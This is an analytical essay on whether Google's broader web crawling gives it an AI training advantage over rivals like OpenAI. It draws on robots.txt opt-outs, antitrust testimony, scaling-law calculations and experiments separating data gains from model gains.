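Resoneo (2026), a search-marketing consultancy, measured how often ChatGPT relies on Labrador in 424 answers from free accounts using the fast "instant" mode. Labrador supplied all the search results for questions about stable facts, local businesses and products. For questions about live events, such as last night's scores, half the results came from Labrador and half were scraped from Google. Paid accounts and slower modes may work differently, and Peec AI found that ChatGPT as a whole still uses at least eight other providers.

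The index also does not seem to depend on OpenAI's content deals. *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports no difference in how the index served sites with and without a licence agreement.

These studies show where ChatGPT's results come from, but they provide little evidence of how many pages Labrador contains. An index can answer most common questions while covering a small part of the web, because people tend to ask about the same things. Stacked Marketer's *ChatGPT is building its own search index while your clicks disappear* (2026) gives the closest figure to a size, a report it attributes to Peec AI of an OpenAI crawling experiment of up to a billion pages. A billion pages would be 0.25% of Google's index in 2020. But the index could be larger than the experiment, and a marketing newsletter's summary is weak evidence.

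#### The Cloudflare pilot

In July 2026 Cloudflare began helping OpenAI find web pages. It had just announced a research programme to explore sharing, with its customers' agreement, signals about which pages have changed and which are attracting visitors (*Making AI search smarter*). A week later it named OpenAI as a partner. The pilot feeds data on how fresh pages are and the quality of their traffic into ChatGPT's search system, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare spent a year blocking AI crawlers*.

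Such signals could remove part of Google's advantage. A crawler normally has to revisit a page to learn whether it has changed, so keeping a large index current takes an enormous number of requests, most of them wasted. Cloudflare handles the traffic to its customers' pages and can tell OpenAI which ones are worth visiting. OpenAI can then use the saved requests to fetch pages it has never fetched before. In an October post, Cloudflare (2026) listed the aims of the joint work as finding useful content, keeping up with changes and making fewer wasted requests.

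*ChatGPT Search Can Draw On More Pages After A Cloudflare Pilot* (Southern, 2026) reports Cloudflare's claim that its signals helped OpenAI index hundreds of millions of new pages for ChatGPT search. Even 900 million pages would be less than 0.25% of the 400 billion documents in Google's 2020 index. The new pages are for search and may never reach OpenAI's training corpus.

By November OpenAI was paying Cloudflare for the hints about when pages change, according to *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026). Cloudflare therefore earns money by helping one of Google's main competitors close the gap that Prince had said the market might never overcome.

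## Whether wider crawling gives a training advantage

Google trains Gemini on pages that Googlebot has fetched, so a wider crawl could give it better models. But websites can let Google list their pages in search while refusing to let it train on them, and many of the extra pages may add little. Even 3.2 times as much unique text would improve a model by less than half of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher, according to Chinchilla's formula. A rival could get nearly all of that improvement by training on its own text about three times. A large index has a much clearer benefit when a chatbot looks up pages to answer a question.

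### Pages Google can list but not train on

Suppose a local newspaper wants readers from Google but doesn't want AI companies to train on its articles. It can ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site by adding the lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /" to its robots.txt file, but crawlers can ignore such requests.

Blocking Googlebot in the same way would remove the newspaper from Google's search results. Google therefore lets sites refuse AI training under another name in robots.txt, Google-Extended. No separate crawler has that name, so Googlebot still fetches the articles, and the entry only tells Google how it may use them. It applies to the Gemini apps and to the Gemini models that Google offers developers through Vertex AI. It covers both training and looking up pages to answer questions, and does not affect search ranking, Search Engine Journal reports.

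Google's search division did not have to follow these opt-outs. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, confirmed in court in 2025 that the division could train Gemini on opted-out pages "for use in search", according to Futurism's *Permission Planted*. Search use includes AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results.

The opt-outs seem to have removed a lot of text from Gemini's main corpus. In Google's *Search GenAI &lt;&gt; Gemini v3* (2024), a draft plan that became a court exhibit, engineers proposed restoring that text for a version of Gemini dedicated to search. They estimated that filtering had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens from one subset, apparently the languages of India. The exhibit gives the 160 billion figure only for that subset, though Futurism describes it as Google's total.

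In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) moved to close the gap for search by ordering Google to let publishers withhold pages from its generative AI, both inside and outside search. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the order covers training, fine-tuning and grounding (looking up pages to support an answer). Most of it was due to take effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until March 2027 to add grounding controls for individual pages.

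The order doesn't require Google to remove what its models have already learned, and Google may still use opted-out pages that appear in open datasets. The order applies only to answers shown to users in the UK, although Google plans to offer the new search controls worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). The CMA also decided against making Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, the remedy Cloudflare wanted, because it expected better controls to cost much less.

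Cloudflare had planned to block Googlebot on sites that refused AI training, but on 15 September 2026 it instead added a milder option called "Disallow AI Training", according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. The option blocks the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon but lets in the search crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft. It also adds a request in robots.txt not to train on the pages. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training, while under 1% refuse search crawlers. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs. Microsoft plans to follow the robots.txt request from early 2027.

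The table shows what the newspaper's choices mean for Google and OpenAI if both companies comply and neither gets the articles elsewhere.

| Newspaper's choice | Google can list the articles | Google can train its Gemini app models on them | OpenAI can train on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse GPTBot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refuse Google-Extended | Yes | No | Yes |
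| Cloudflare's "Disallow AI Training" | Yes | No | No |
| Cloudflare's "Block" | No | No | No |

Google gets a training advantage only from sites in the second row. That row used to include any newspaper that blocked AI crawlers through Cloudflare and did not know about Google-Extended. The new option moves those newspapers to the fourth row, where Google has the articles but has agreed not to train on them.

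### Evidence from the Google search case

The best public evidence of how Google uses its crawl comes from *United States v. Google*. Federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in spring 2025 he heard evidence on how to restore competition, much of it about AI.

Google pretrains Gemini on the Google Common Corpus, according to Marie Haynes, a search consultant who quotes the court's opinion. The corpus comes from a store of documents that Googlebot visited at least once "in the last few months". Googlebot's reach therefore affects what Gemini can learn. But the recency limit weakens the argument that Google benefits from decades of crawling, since a page that disappeared in 2010 would not be in that store.

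Gregory Durrett, a computer scientist who testified for the government, argued that Google's search business helps it build better models. In his slides, *Testimony of Prof. Gregory Durrett* (2025), he notes that Common Crawl captured about 27 billion pages in 2024, while Google crawls billions of pages a day. The public version redacts Google's exact number. Even at 1 billion pages a day, Google would fetch as many pages in 27 days as Common Crawl captured that year, although many of Google's fetches are repeat visits to the same pages.

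Durrett also pointed to a use of search data that doesn't depend on the number of pages. In an internal email from June 2024, a Google employee wrote that the Gemini team had just received approval to use several search signals in pretraining, which the team wanted to use to give more weight to authoritative pages and less to spam. Search signals draw on years of evidence about which pages people find useful, so they might be better for selecting training text than a classifier that uses only the words on a page.

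The email shows that Google approved the plan, but not that the plan improved Gemini. Marie Haynes reports that the court found Google does not train Gemini on users' clicks and queries. Google had considered doing so but decided that the benefits did not justify it. Page-quality signals are a different kind of data, so the team could still have used them. But the finding is evidence against the idea that all of Google's search data improves its models.

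Phiroze Parakh, a senior engineering director at Google, testified that the company had used search data to pretrain the model behind AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google Search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition* (2025). The testimony does not establish that the same data went into the general Gemini models.

Google's economics expert, Lorin Hitt, argued that developers have many accessible, high-quality sources of text that can replace one another. Durrett replied that Hitt had ignored Google's search index and its ability to filter text using search data. Durrett also said that synthetic data was widely considered experimental. That objection is now weaker, because developers have since disclosed large pretraining sets made partly or mostly of synthetic text.

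Durrett compared two open datasets, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, to show that filtering matters. Both come from Common Crawl, so the comparison is also evidence that a developer without a search engine can make large gains by choosing pages better. Durrett's slides include no test of how much Google's index or signals improve a model.

### The order to share index data

Judge Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* reports that the judgment runs for six years and covers data from Google's web index and data on how people use its search engine. Most of the judgment's provisions were due to take effect by mid-2026.

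The index data that Google was ordered to share seems to describe pages rather than contain their text. Particle News' *Google seeks stay of court ordered search data sharing*, an aggregator's summary, lists its contents as web addresses, the times when Google first and last crawled each page, and spam scores. A competitor could use these to find pages it had missed and avoid spam. It would still have to fetch the pages itself, and a newspaper that blocks GPTBot would continue to do so. The order would therefore help rivals find pages much more than it would help them get permission to train on them.

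Google appealed and asked to pause sharing data and supplying search results to competitors during the appeal. It argued that it could never take back what it had disclosed, according to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2026) opposed the pause, partly because it considered the order important for competition in AI.

The two sides were still arguing in October 2026. Google told the trial court that the government's proposals for carrying out the order went too far, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides were also appealing, and the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October. The appeals court had not yet scheduled a hearing. Both sides had asked for it to be held as early as 9 December, according to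 Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Looking pages up instead of training on them

A chatbot can use a web page it was not trained on. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for relevant pages and adds their text to the user's question, and the model writes an answer based on both. Durrett gave the example of asking who performed with Kendrick Lamar at the 2025 Super Bowl. A model trained in October 2024 could not answer from its training data, but it could answer easily if given an article about the show.

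Missing one page matters much more for retrieval than for training. Suppose the local newspaper is the only site that reports the result of a council by-election. A chatbot whose search index lacks that article can't find the result, but a model that never trained on it can still learn how by-elections work, and how to write about them, from thousands of other pages.

Retrieval also helps with obscure facts that a model may have seen in training but not remembered. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 38.2% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, when it had to rely on memory. One question was which woman a particular British linguist married in 1985. Durrett noted that such questions become easy once the model can look up the right page.

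Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, confirmed that the Gemini app uses Google's search index through a system called FastSearch, according to trial testimony published by the US Department of Justice. Marie Haynes explains that FastSearch returns a short list of pages more quickly than a full Google search, but the results are of lower quality.

Competitors described the lack of a comparable index as a problem. OpenAI's Nick Turley estimated that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on rare queries. He expected many of these to fall in the last 20% of searches, which OpenAI did not aim to cover with its own index. Michael Schechter, who works on Microsoft's Bing, gave the example of someone asking Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, for a good pizza restaurant nearby. If Bing gets few local searches, Copilot may not produce a useful query, and Bing may not have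 good results to return.

Turley and Schechter both worked for companies that could benefit from restrictions on Google. But OpenAI had sought Google's search data in 2024 for its search product, which suggests it wanted help with retrieval well before the hearing. A chatbot with a better index can give better answers even if its model is no better, so comparisons of chatbots with search turned on are weak evidence about training.

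### What 3.2 times as much text is worth

Judging whether wider crawling gives a training advantage requires an estimate of how much extra pages improve a model. Suppose one developer has 15 trillion unique tokens, about the length of the training runs for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and Google has 3.2 times as many, or 48 trillion. That multiple is the higher of Cloudflare's ratios of pages fetched by Googlebot to pages fetched by GPTBot. Using it favors Google, because it assumes that opt-outs, filtering and deduplication don't reduce Google's lead.

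In Chinchilla's formula, the amount of text affects only the text penalty, B/D^β. The 2022 paper rounds β to 0.28, while the calculations so far have used the more precise 0.2849. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants did not fit the original runs well, so they refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got B = 2,085 and β = 0.3658. The table gives the result for each version and compares the improvement with Chinchilla's lead over Gopher under the same constants.

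| Constants | Text penalty, 15 trillion tokens | Text penalty, 48 trillion tokens | Improvement | Share of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, β rounded to 0.28 | 0.084 | 0.061 | 0.023 | 41% |
| 2022, β = 0.2849 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 44% |
| 2024 refit | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 43% |

The refit halves the predicted improvement, but it also roughly halves Chinchilla's predicted lead, so the improvement as a share of that lead hardly changes. If MMLU scores rose in proportion to the fall in loss, Google's extra text would add about 3 points, compared with Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead. This estimate is rough because 48 trillion tokens is nearly 100 times the text used in any training run behind the formula, and today's best models have little room left to improve on MMLU. With Cloudflare's lower ratio of 1.76, the improvement would be about half as large.

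Google would also need to train on 3.2 times as many tokens to get this benefit. A rival with the same computing power could train a model of the same size for just as long by making 3.2 passes through its 15 trillion tokens. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text, that is equivalent to training on 46 trillion fresh tokens. Google's advantage in loss would fall from 0.020 to less than 0.001.

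This result holds even if repeated text is much less useful than new text. If each repeated token were worth only half a new one, the rival would have the equivalent of 31.5 trillion new tokens and would still close about two thirds of the gap.

Google can repeat its text too, so the gap could widen again in longer runs. In a run of 150 trillion tokens, Google would train on its text about three times and the rival would train on its own ten times. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula then gives Google a lead of about 0.002. The true lead could be larger, because the formula doesn't account for overfitting or for Xu and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from unique text. Wider crawling should therefore matter more if training runs become much longer and developers don't find more text elsewhere.

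The pages that only Googlebot fetches may be less useful on average, because GPTBot and Googlebot probably both fetch the most popular and widely linked pages. Many of the extra pages may also be duplicates. If Google's extra 33 trillion tokens were each half as useful as the first 15 trillion, the improvement would fall from 0.020 to 0.014, even if the rival didn't repeat any of its data.

One pipeline got 13.5 times as many tokens as another from the same pages, so differences in processing could easily outweigh a 3.2-fold difference in crawling. A rival that keeps more of what it crawls could end up with more training text than Google.

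The CMA also expected no significant effect on quality when it considered letting publishers withdraw pages from the training of Google's AI search features, though it accepted that there could be some effect. Its reasons included the size of Google's index and Google's ability to pay for content it needed. This was a judgement about the policy's drawbacks, not an experiment, and it concerned the loss of some pages from a very large collection.

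### Where extra pages could matter more

Models with similar average loss can still differ greatly in particular subjects. The case that wider crawling gives an advantage is much stronger for text that is scarce elsewhere.

Rare languages are the clearest example. Google estimated in 2024 that opt-outs reduced the available text from 160 billion tokens to 80 billion. Restoring the missing text would lower the loss by 0.058 if a model trained on nothing else, almost three times the improvement from increasing a training set from 15 trillion tokens to 48 trillion. The real effect would be smaller, because a model also learns from other languages, and Sedova and colleagues found that developers can usefully repeat text in a scarce language 15 to 20 times. Google's engineers still thought the missing text was worth restoring, and listed better pretraining data as a way to meet their quality goals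 for search. Permission also matters here, because Google had already crawled the text but had removed it from Gemini's main corpus.

Specialist pages may contain facts that appear nowhere else. If only one newspaper reported a by-election result, a model can't learn it by rereading other pages. Durrett made this point with a study of biographies written by ChatGPT, which were less accurate for less well-known people. A model could miss millions of such facts with almost no change in its average loss, because each fact affects only a few tokens. The missing facts would matter most to someone using a model without search, or asking it to connect obscure findings that no single query would bring together.

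Fresh pages are another possible advantage, though mostly for retrieval. Googlebot's frequent visits give Google recent text for each new model, but pretraining takes weeks or months, and the model then stays in use while the world changes. Looking up an article on the latest by-election result is quicker and cheaper than retraining the model.

Video could be Google's most distinctive source, because Google owns YouTube. In the 2024 draft plan, Google engineers suggested investigating a large collection of YouTube videos that they might use for search but not for Gemini or Vertex AI. So at least then, Google did not treat all of YouTube as available for every model. If models turn out to learn much from video that they can't learn from text, Google would have an advantage that its rivals would struggle to copy, but it would come from owning YouTube, not from crawling more of the web.

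### Crawl rank and model rank

If wider crawling helped training a lot, companies that crawl more should tend to have better models. The table ranks four companies by the share of pages their main crawlers fetched in Cloudflare's two samples.

| Company | Crawl rank, Oct–Nov 2025 | Crawl rank, Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 1 | Led on most benchmarks in November 2025 |
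| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | Among the leaders |
| Anthropic | 4 | 2 | Among the leaders |
| Microsoft | 3 | 4 | Behind the other three |

Google's position fits the claim, but the others fit it less well. Anthropic came last in the first sample and second in the next, two months later, but its models did not go from worst to second best in that time. Microsoft has run a search engine for far longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed. The court's 2024 ruling said that only Google and Bing had comprehensive web indexes, though it considered Bing's poor. Yet Microsoft has relied heavily on OpenAI's models for its products. Having a search index was not enough to produce a leading model, though Microsoft is an imperfect test because its partnership with OpenAI gave it less reason to build one.

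Four companies are too few to show much. If crawling had no effect and the ranks were random, the company with the widest crawl would still have the best model one time in four. Even a perfect match between the two rankings would happen by chance one time in 24.

The result also depends on when the models are ranked. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. If the model ranking puts Google first, then OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, a reasonable order for November 2025, its correlation with crawling is 0.8 in both samples. If the order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the correlation is −0.4 in the first sample and 0.4 in the second. The top three are close enough that a new release or a different benchmark can change their order.

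A larger sample would not fully solve the problem, because Google also has its own AI chips, a great deal of money and one of the largest groups of AI researchers, any of which could explain a good model. To isolate the effect of crawling, a developer would have to train the same model twice with the same computing power, once on everything Googlebot fetched and once on only the pages a rival's crawler could reach.

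## Experiments that separate better data from better models

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a small experiment that separates the effects of better text and better models. They tested combinations of model designs and public text datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest computing budget, six years of better text had made training 12 times as efficient, while six years of better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Nearly all of the improvement from data came from choosing text better, and hardly any from having more of it, so the result does not confirm that a shortage of text would halt progress.

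### The Patel and Han experiment

For each of the seven years, Patel and Han picked one public corpus and one open model recipe, meaning the model's design and training settings. The recipes ran from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The first corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last was UltraFineWeb, which draws on crawls of the whole web and uses a classifier to find the pages most likely to improve a model.

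They trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10^18 operations each, and also trained models at four other budgets between 10^17 and 10^19. For each combination, they varied model size to find the best split between parameters and tokens.

Patel and Han couldn't rank the results by loss, because a model predicts text well when it resembles the training data, whether that is news and blogs or textbook-like pages. The choice of test text would therefore decide the ranking. They used loss only to pick the best model size for a given recipe and corpus. To compare corpora, they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

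The next step was to convert scores into compute efficiency, meaning how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. In the made-up grid below, suppose that each of the four models used 10^19 operations, and that each tenfold increase in computation adds 4 points to any model's score.

| | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 40 | 44 |
| New recipe | 42 | 46 |

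The new corpus adds 4 points, as much as a tenfold increase in compute, so the old recipe needs only 10^18 operations with it to match the original model's score of 40. The new recipe adds 2 points, which is equivalent to √10 ≈ 3.2 times the compute. Together they add 6 points, the sum of their separate effects, which is equivalent to 10 × √10 ≈ 32 times the compute.

In the real grid, adding a fixed number of points for each recipe to a fixed number for each corpus explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% includes noise as well as interactions between recipe and corpus. Patel and Han conclude that a better recipe rarely needs a particular corpus to work, and that a better corpus rarely needs a particular recipe.

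However, the efficiency gains did not multiply as they do in the made-up grid. Replacing the 2019 recipe and corpus with the 2025 ones multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas the product of the separate gains is 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. A slightly lower score can make the efficiency gain much smaller. If the best model in the made-up grid had scored 44.7 rather than 46, the combined gain would have been 15-fold rather than 32-fold.

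It is hard to say what share of the progress came from data, because the split depends on which improvement is counted first. Suppose both separate gains are measured from the 2019 pair. If the better text is added first, it contributes a 12-fold gain and the better recipe adds only 1.25-fold. If the better recipe is added first, it contributes 3.7-fold and the text adds about 4-fold. Data contributes more in either order, but only slightly more in the second.

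The ranking of datasets also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources including medical papers, code, patents and court opinions, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Much of the Pile's text is little help with general multiple-choice questions, and a programming test might well have reversed the order.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed a similar experiment a year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and predicted that data would matter more. Millidge admitted to having little detailed evidence, but noted that developers choose text resembling the tasks they want models to do, including the benchmarks, so "better" data means better for those tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 and does far better on tests, but Llama 2 probably knows more about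 obscure forum posts from 2008. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain therefore reflects improvement on one kind of question, and is weaker evidence of how much the models learned overall.

### More text and better-chosen text

A developer can improve a training corpus by adding unique tokens or by choosing better ones. Only the first requires a larger supply of text. By Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 operations would train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more tokens than that. Patel and Han's later corpora were far larger, but training a model of this size did not require the extra text.

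A larger supply can still help indirectly, by letting a developer be more selective. DCLM-Baseline's pipeline keeps 2.1% of its raw text, so producing 5.8 billion tokens would take about 280 billion raw tokens, which are easy to find. Producing 36 trillion tokens, the size of Qwen3's training set, would take about 1,700 trillion, more than three times the estimated total for the indexed web. A developer at that scale has to filter less strictly, repeat text or get text elsewhere. The largest models therefore probably can't get the full 12-fold gain.

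Developers can also differ in how efficiently they use text. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares GPT-2 with later replications by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, going through a small corpus roughly ten times. Karpathy needed fewer than 30 billion tokens from the educational dataset FineWeb-Edu to match the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, and fewer than 10 billion to match the smallest.

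The post attributes a 2- to 4-fold gain to better text, and estimates a gain of about 10-fold once the comparison also includes having more text, avoiding needless repeats and choosing a better balance between text and model size. This suggests that some of the gain people credit to better data comes from how the data is used. The estimates are rough because OpenAI published few details of GPT-2's training, and FineWeb-Edu may simply resemble HellaSwag more closely than GPT-2's corpus did.

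### Earlier estimates of algorithmic progress

Before these experiments, researchers usually estimated progress from published models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models released between 2012 and 2023 and tested on two standard bodies of text. They fitted a version of Chinchilla's formula in which each token and parameter becomes more useful every year. For text, the adjustment is:

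D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

D is the number of training tokens, Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year and b is the rate of improvement. D_eff is the amount of text that would have been equally useful in the reference year. A similar formula adjusts the number of parameters. The team found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Growth in computing power still contributed more to performance than these efficiency gains did.

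Researchers called the gains algorithmic progress, but the formula attributes any improvement in training efficiency to the passage of time. A better data filter and a better architecture could both raise D_eff, so the fit can't separate their effects.

Other estimates of the speed seem similar but are very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about 4-fold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and another estimate of about 3-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, finds that the error ranges of published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One reason is that the 2024 method assumed all laboratories had equally good techniques at any given time. A critic calculated that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower.

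Ho's best guess is now that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, including gains from training after the base model, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. At 10-fold, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that changes in model design alone could explain so much, and suggests that better data also contributed, as did improvements that help more as models grow.

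*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the second idea by comparing transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, the previous standard. An LSTM reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token. The team trained both kinds of model, at sizes up to about 29 million parameters, on the same text so that they could compare them by loss.

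The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The team extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10^22 operations, and estimated that the change from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. Following Chinchilla's rule instead of the older one reduced it by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted by another 2.6. The 3.7 matches Patel and Han's figure for models only by coincidence.

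The total is about 3,360-fold, compared with 22,000-fold from Ho and colleagues' rate over roughly the same period. Data improvements missing from the total could explain some of the gap, but Gundlach and colleagues also list tokenizers, smaller innovations and errors in their own extrapolation, which covers several orders of magnitude, as possible explanations. If the measured difference in how the two designs scale were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

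The team relied on an earlier comparison of datasets instead of running their own. They put the gain from better data at no more than about 3-fold, because most older web datasets in that comparison differed by no more than that at 10^20 to 10^22 operations. However, one newer dataset in the same comparison showed a 10-fold gain, much closer to Patel and Han's result.

The starting date also explains much of the difference between the two studies. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their 3.7-fold gain for models leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach's team found that four later improvements to the design and training schedule together gave small transformers only a 1.33-fold gain. Architecture may well have mattered most over the whole period from 2012 to 2023, and data may well have mattered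 more from 2019 onwards.

### What small training runs leave out

Patel and Han's largest runs used about one 50-millionth as much computation as the largest known training run, Grok 4's. They acknowledge that this small scale could distort both results.

Mohri and colleagues found that filtering helps small models more than large ones, so testing on small models probably makes the gain from better data look too large. Patel and Han make the same argument about leading models, especially overtrained ones, which would have to repeat their training text dozens of times if it were strictly filtered.

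Small-scale experiments like Patel and Han's probably underestimate the gain from better models. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), Millidge argues that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove obstacles to larger runs. For example, transformers score how relevant each earlier token is, and in large models these scores can grow until training becomes unstable. QK normalisation, which OLMo-2 uses, limits this growth. It hardly changes the loss of a small model, so a small-scale experiment would show almost no benefit from it, but a large run might fail without it.

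Sparse models are Millidge's clearest example. The largest have about 10 trillion parameters, while the largest dense models have hundreds of billions. Another example is the optimiser, the rule for updating parameters. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that simple optimisers could not support large-scale training, which became possible only with a method called Adam. In Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, Adam's successor was only 1.67 times as efficient as the older method, but the older method made training much less stable.

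A single efficiency figure can't capture this kind of progress. If the old method can't reach a given level of performance with any amount of computation, the gain from the new one is infinite or undefined. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain in efficiency for image recognition, but argued that making a capability possible at all was worth far more.

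The 3.7-fold figure may be low even for small models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also examines the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Contestants must use the same dataset, so they can improve only the model and the training method. The results are consistent with a gain of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or 17-fold over six years, which is more than Patel and Han found for data.

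Speedrun contestants, by contrast, tune everything for one target, and the speedrun's founder expects some of their tricks not to work in larger models. Still, the speedrun shows how much the answer depends on which recipe represents each year. Patel and Han chose recipes they considered representative, not the best available, and tuned little besides the learning rate. They expect the uncertainty in their model figure to exceed their error bars.

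### If the stock of text is fixed

Patel and Han's result is about choosing text, while the forecast that developers will use up public text around 2028 is about the amount available. "Data" therefore has two meanings in the argument that progress will slow because it came mostly from data and data is running out.

The gains from choosing better text are also limited. If only a tenth of a corpus is useful and the rest teaches a model nothing, removing the useless part makes training ten times as efficient, but a developer can do that only once. Further progress requires better text or better ways to learn from it. Most of the corpora in the experiment came from Common Crawl's archive, and Patel and Han describe this kind of progress as using up a finite stock. They did not test synthetic data, text from new sources or material written by experts, any of which could raise the limit.

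Losing the gains from better data would slow progress less than the 12-fold figure suggests. Computing power for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves 1.57-fold a year, together they equal a hundredfold increase in computation every 27 months. With only the model improvements, at 1.24-fold a year, that would take 30 months. The efficiency rates come from tiny models, so they are only a rough guide. The calculation also assumes that developers can keep making good use of more computation, which a shortage of unique text could prevent.

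Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested that automated AI researchers could speed up data work. Many past improvements came from training models on different selections of text and keeping the selection that worked best, and an automated researcher could run such tests continuously. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview with Patel, Greenblatt argues that AI research suits automation because a system can measure partial progress, such as getting halfway to a target loss, and because the gains from separate improvements usually add up.

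The experiments only partly support the last point. Patel and Han's combined gain was about a third of the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar ratio for changes to the model, where the combined gain was 7.9-fold and the product of the separate gains was 21.7-fold. Improvements do accumulate, but an automated researcher that multiplied their separate gains would overestimate the combined effect.

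Automated researchers would also need computation to test their ideas. The best filter for a small model may be too strict for a large one, so cheap trials could lead them to the wrong choice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the problem for algorithms that work only at large scale:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until T also grows. The same paper offers a less pessimistic reading of the evidence, in which researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more computing power each year. Researchers with a fixed budget might have looked for other kinds of improvement.

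Ho thinks this bottleneck may be weaker for data than for algorithms, since better data might help without a larger training run. But if automated researchers only selected faster from the same text, they would sooner reach the point where better selection stops helping. To go further, they would have to create useful new text or new tasks for models to practise on.

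## What laboratories' pretraining results show

OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for almost three years after GPT-4, then improved quickly in 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, revealed this on 22 November 2026 by publishing the losses of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. The public web did not suddenly grow in 2026, so more web text can't explain most of the change. More computation, better methods and fewer failed runs probably all helped, but OpenAI has not published enough to show how much each contributed.

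### OpenAI's loss series

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large dataset, and argues that better compression is the main source of surprising new abilities. OpenAI measured 13 models on one sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The table gives some of the results, as reported by the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) and the Japanese news site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2.68 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.68 equally likely tokens.

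| Model | Date | Loss of its base model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

These losses are far below 1.693, the lowest that Chinchilla's formula allows, because code is much more predictable than general web text.

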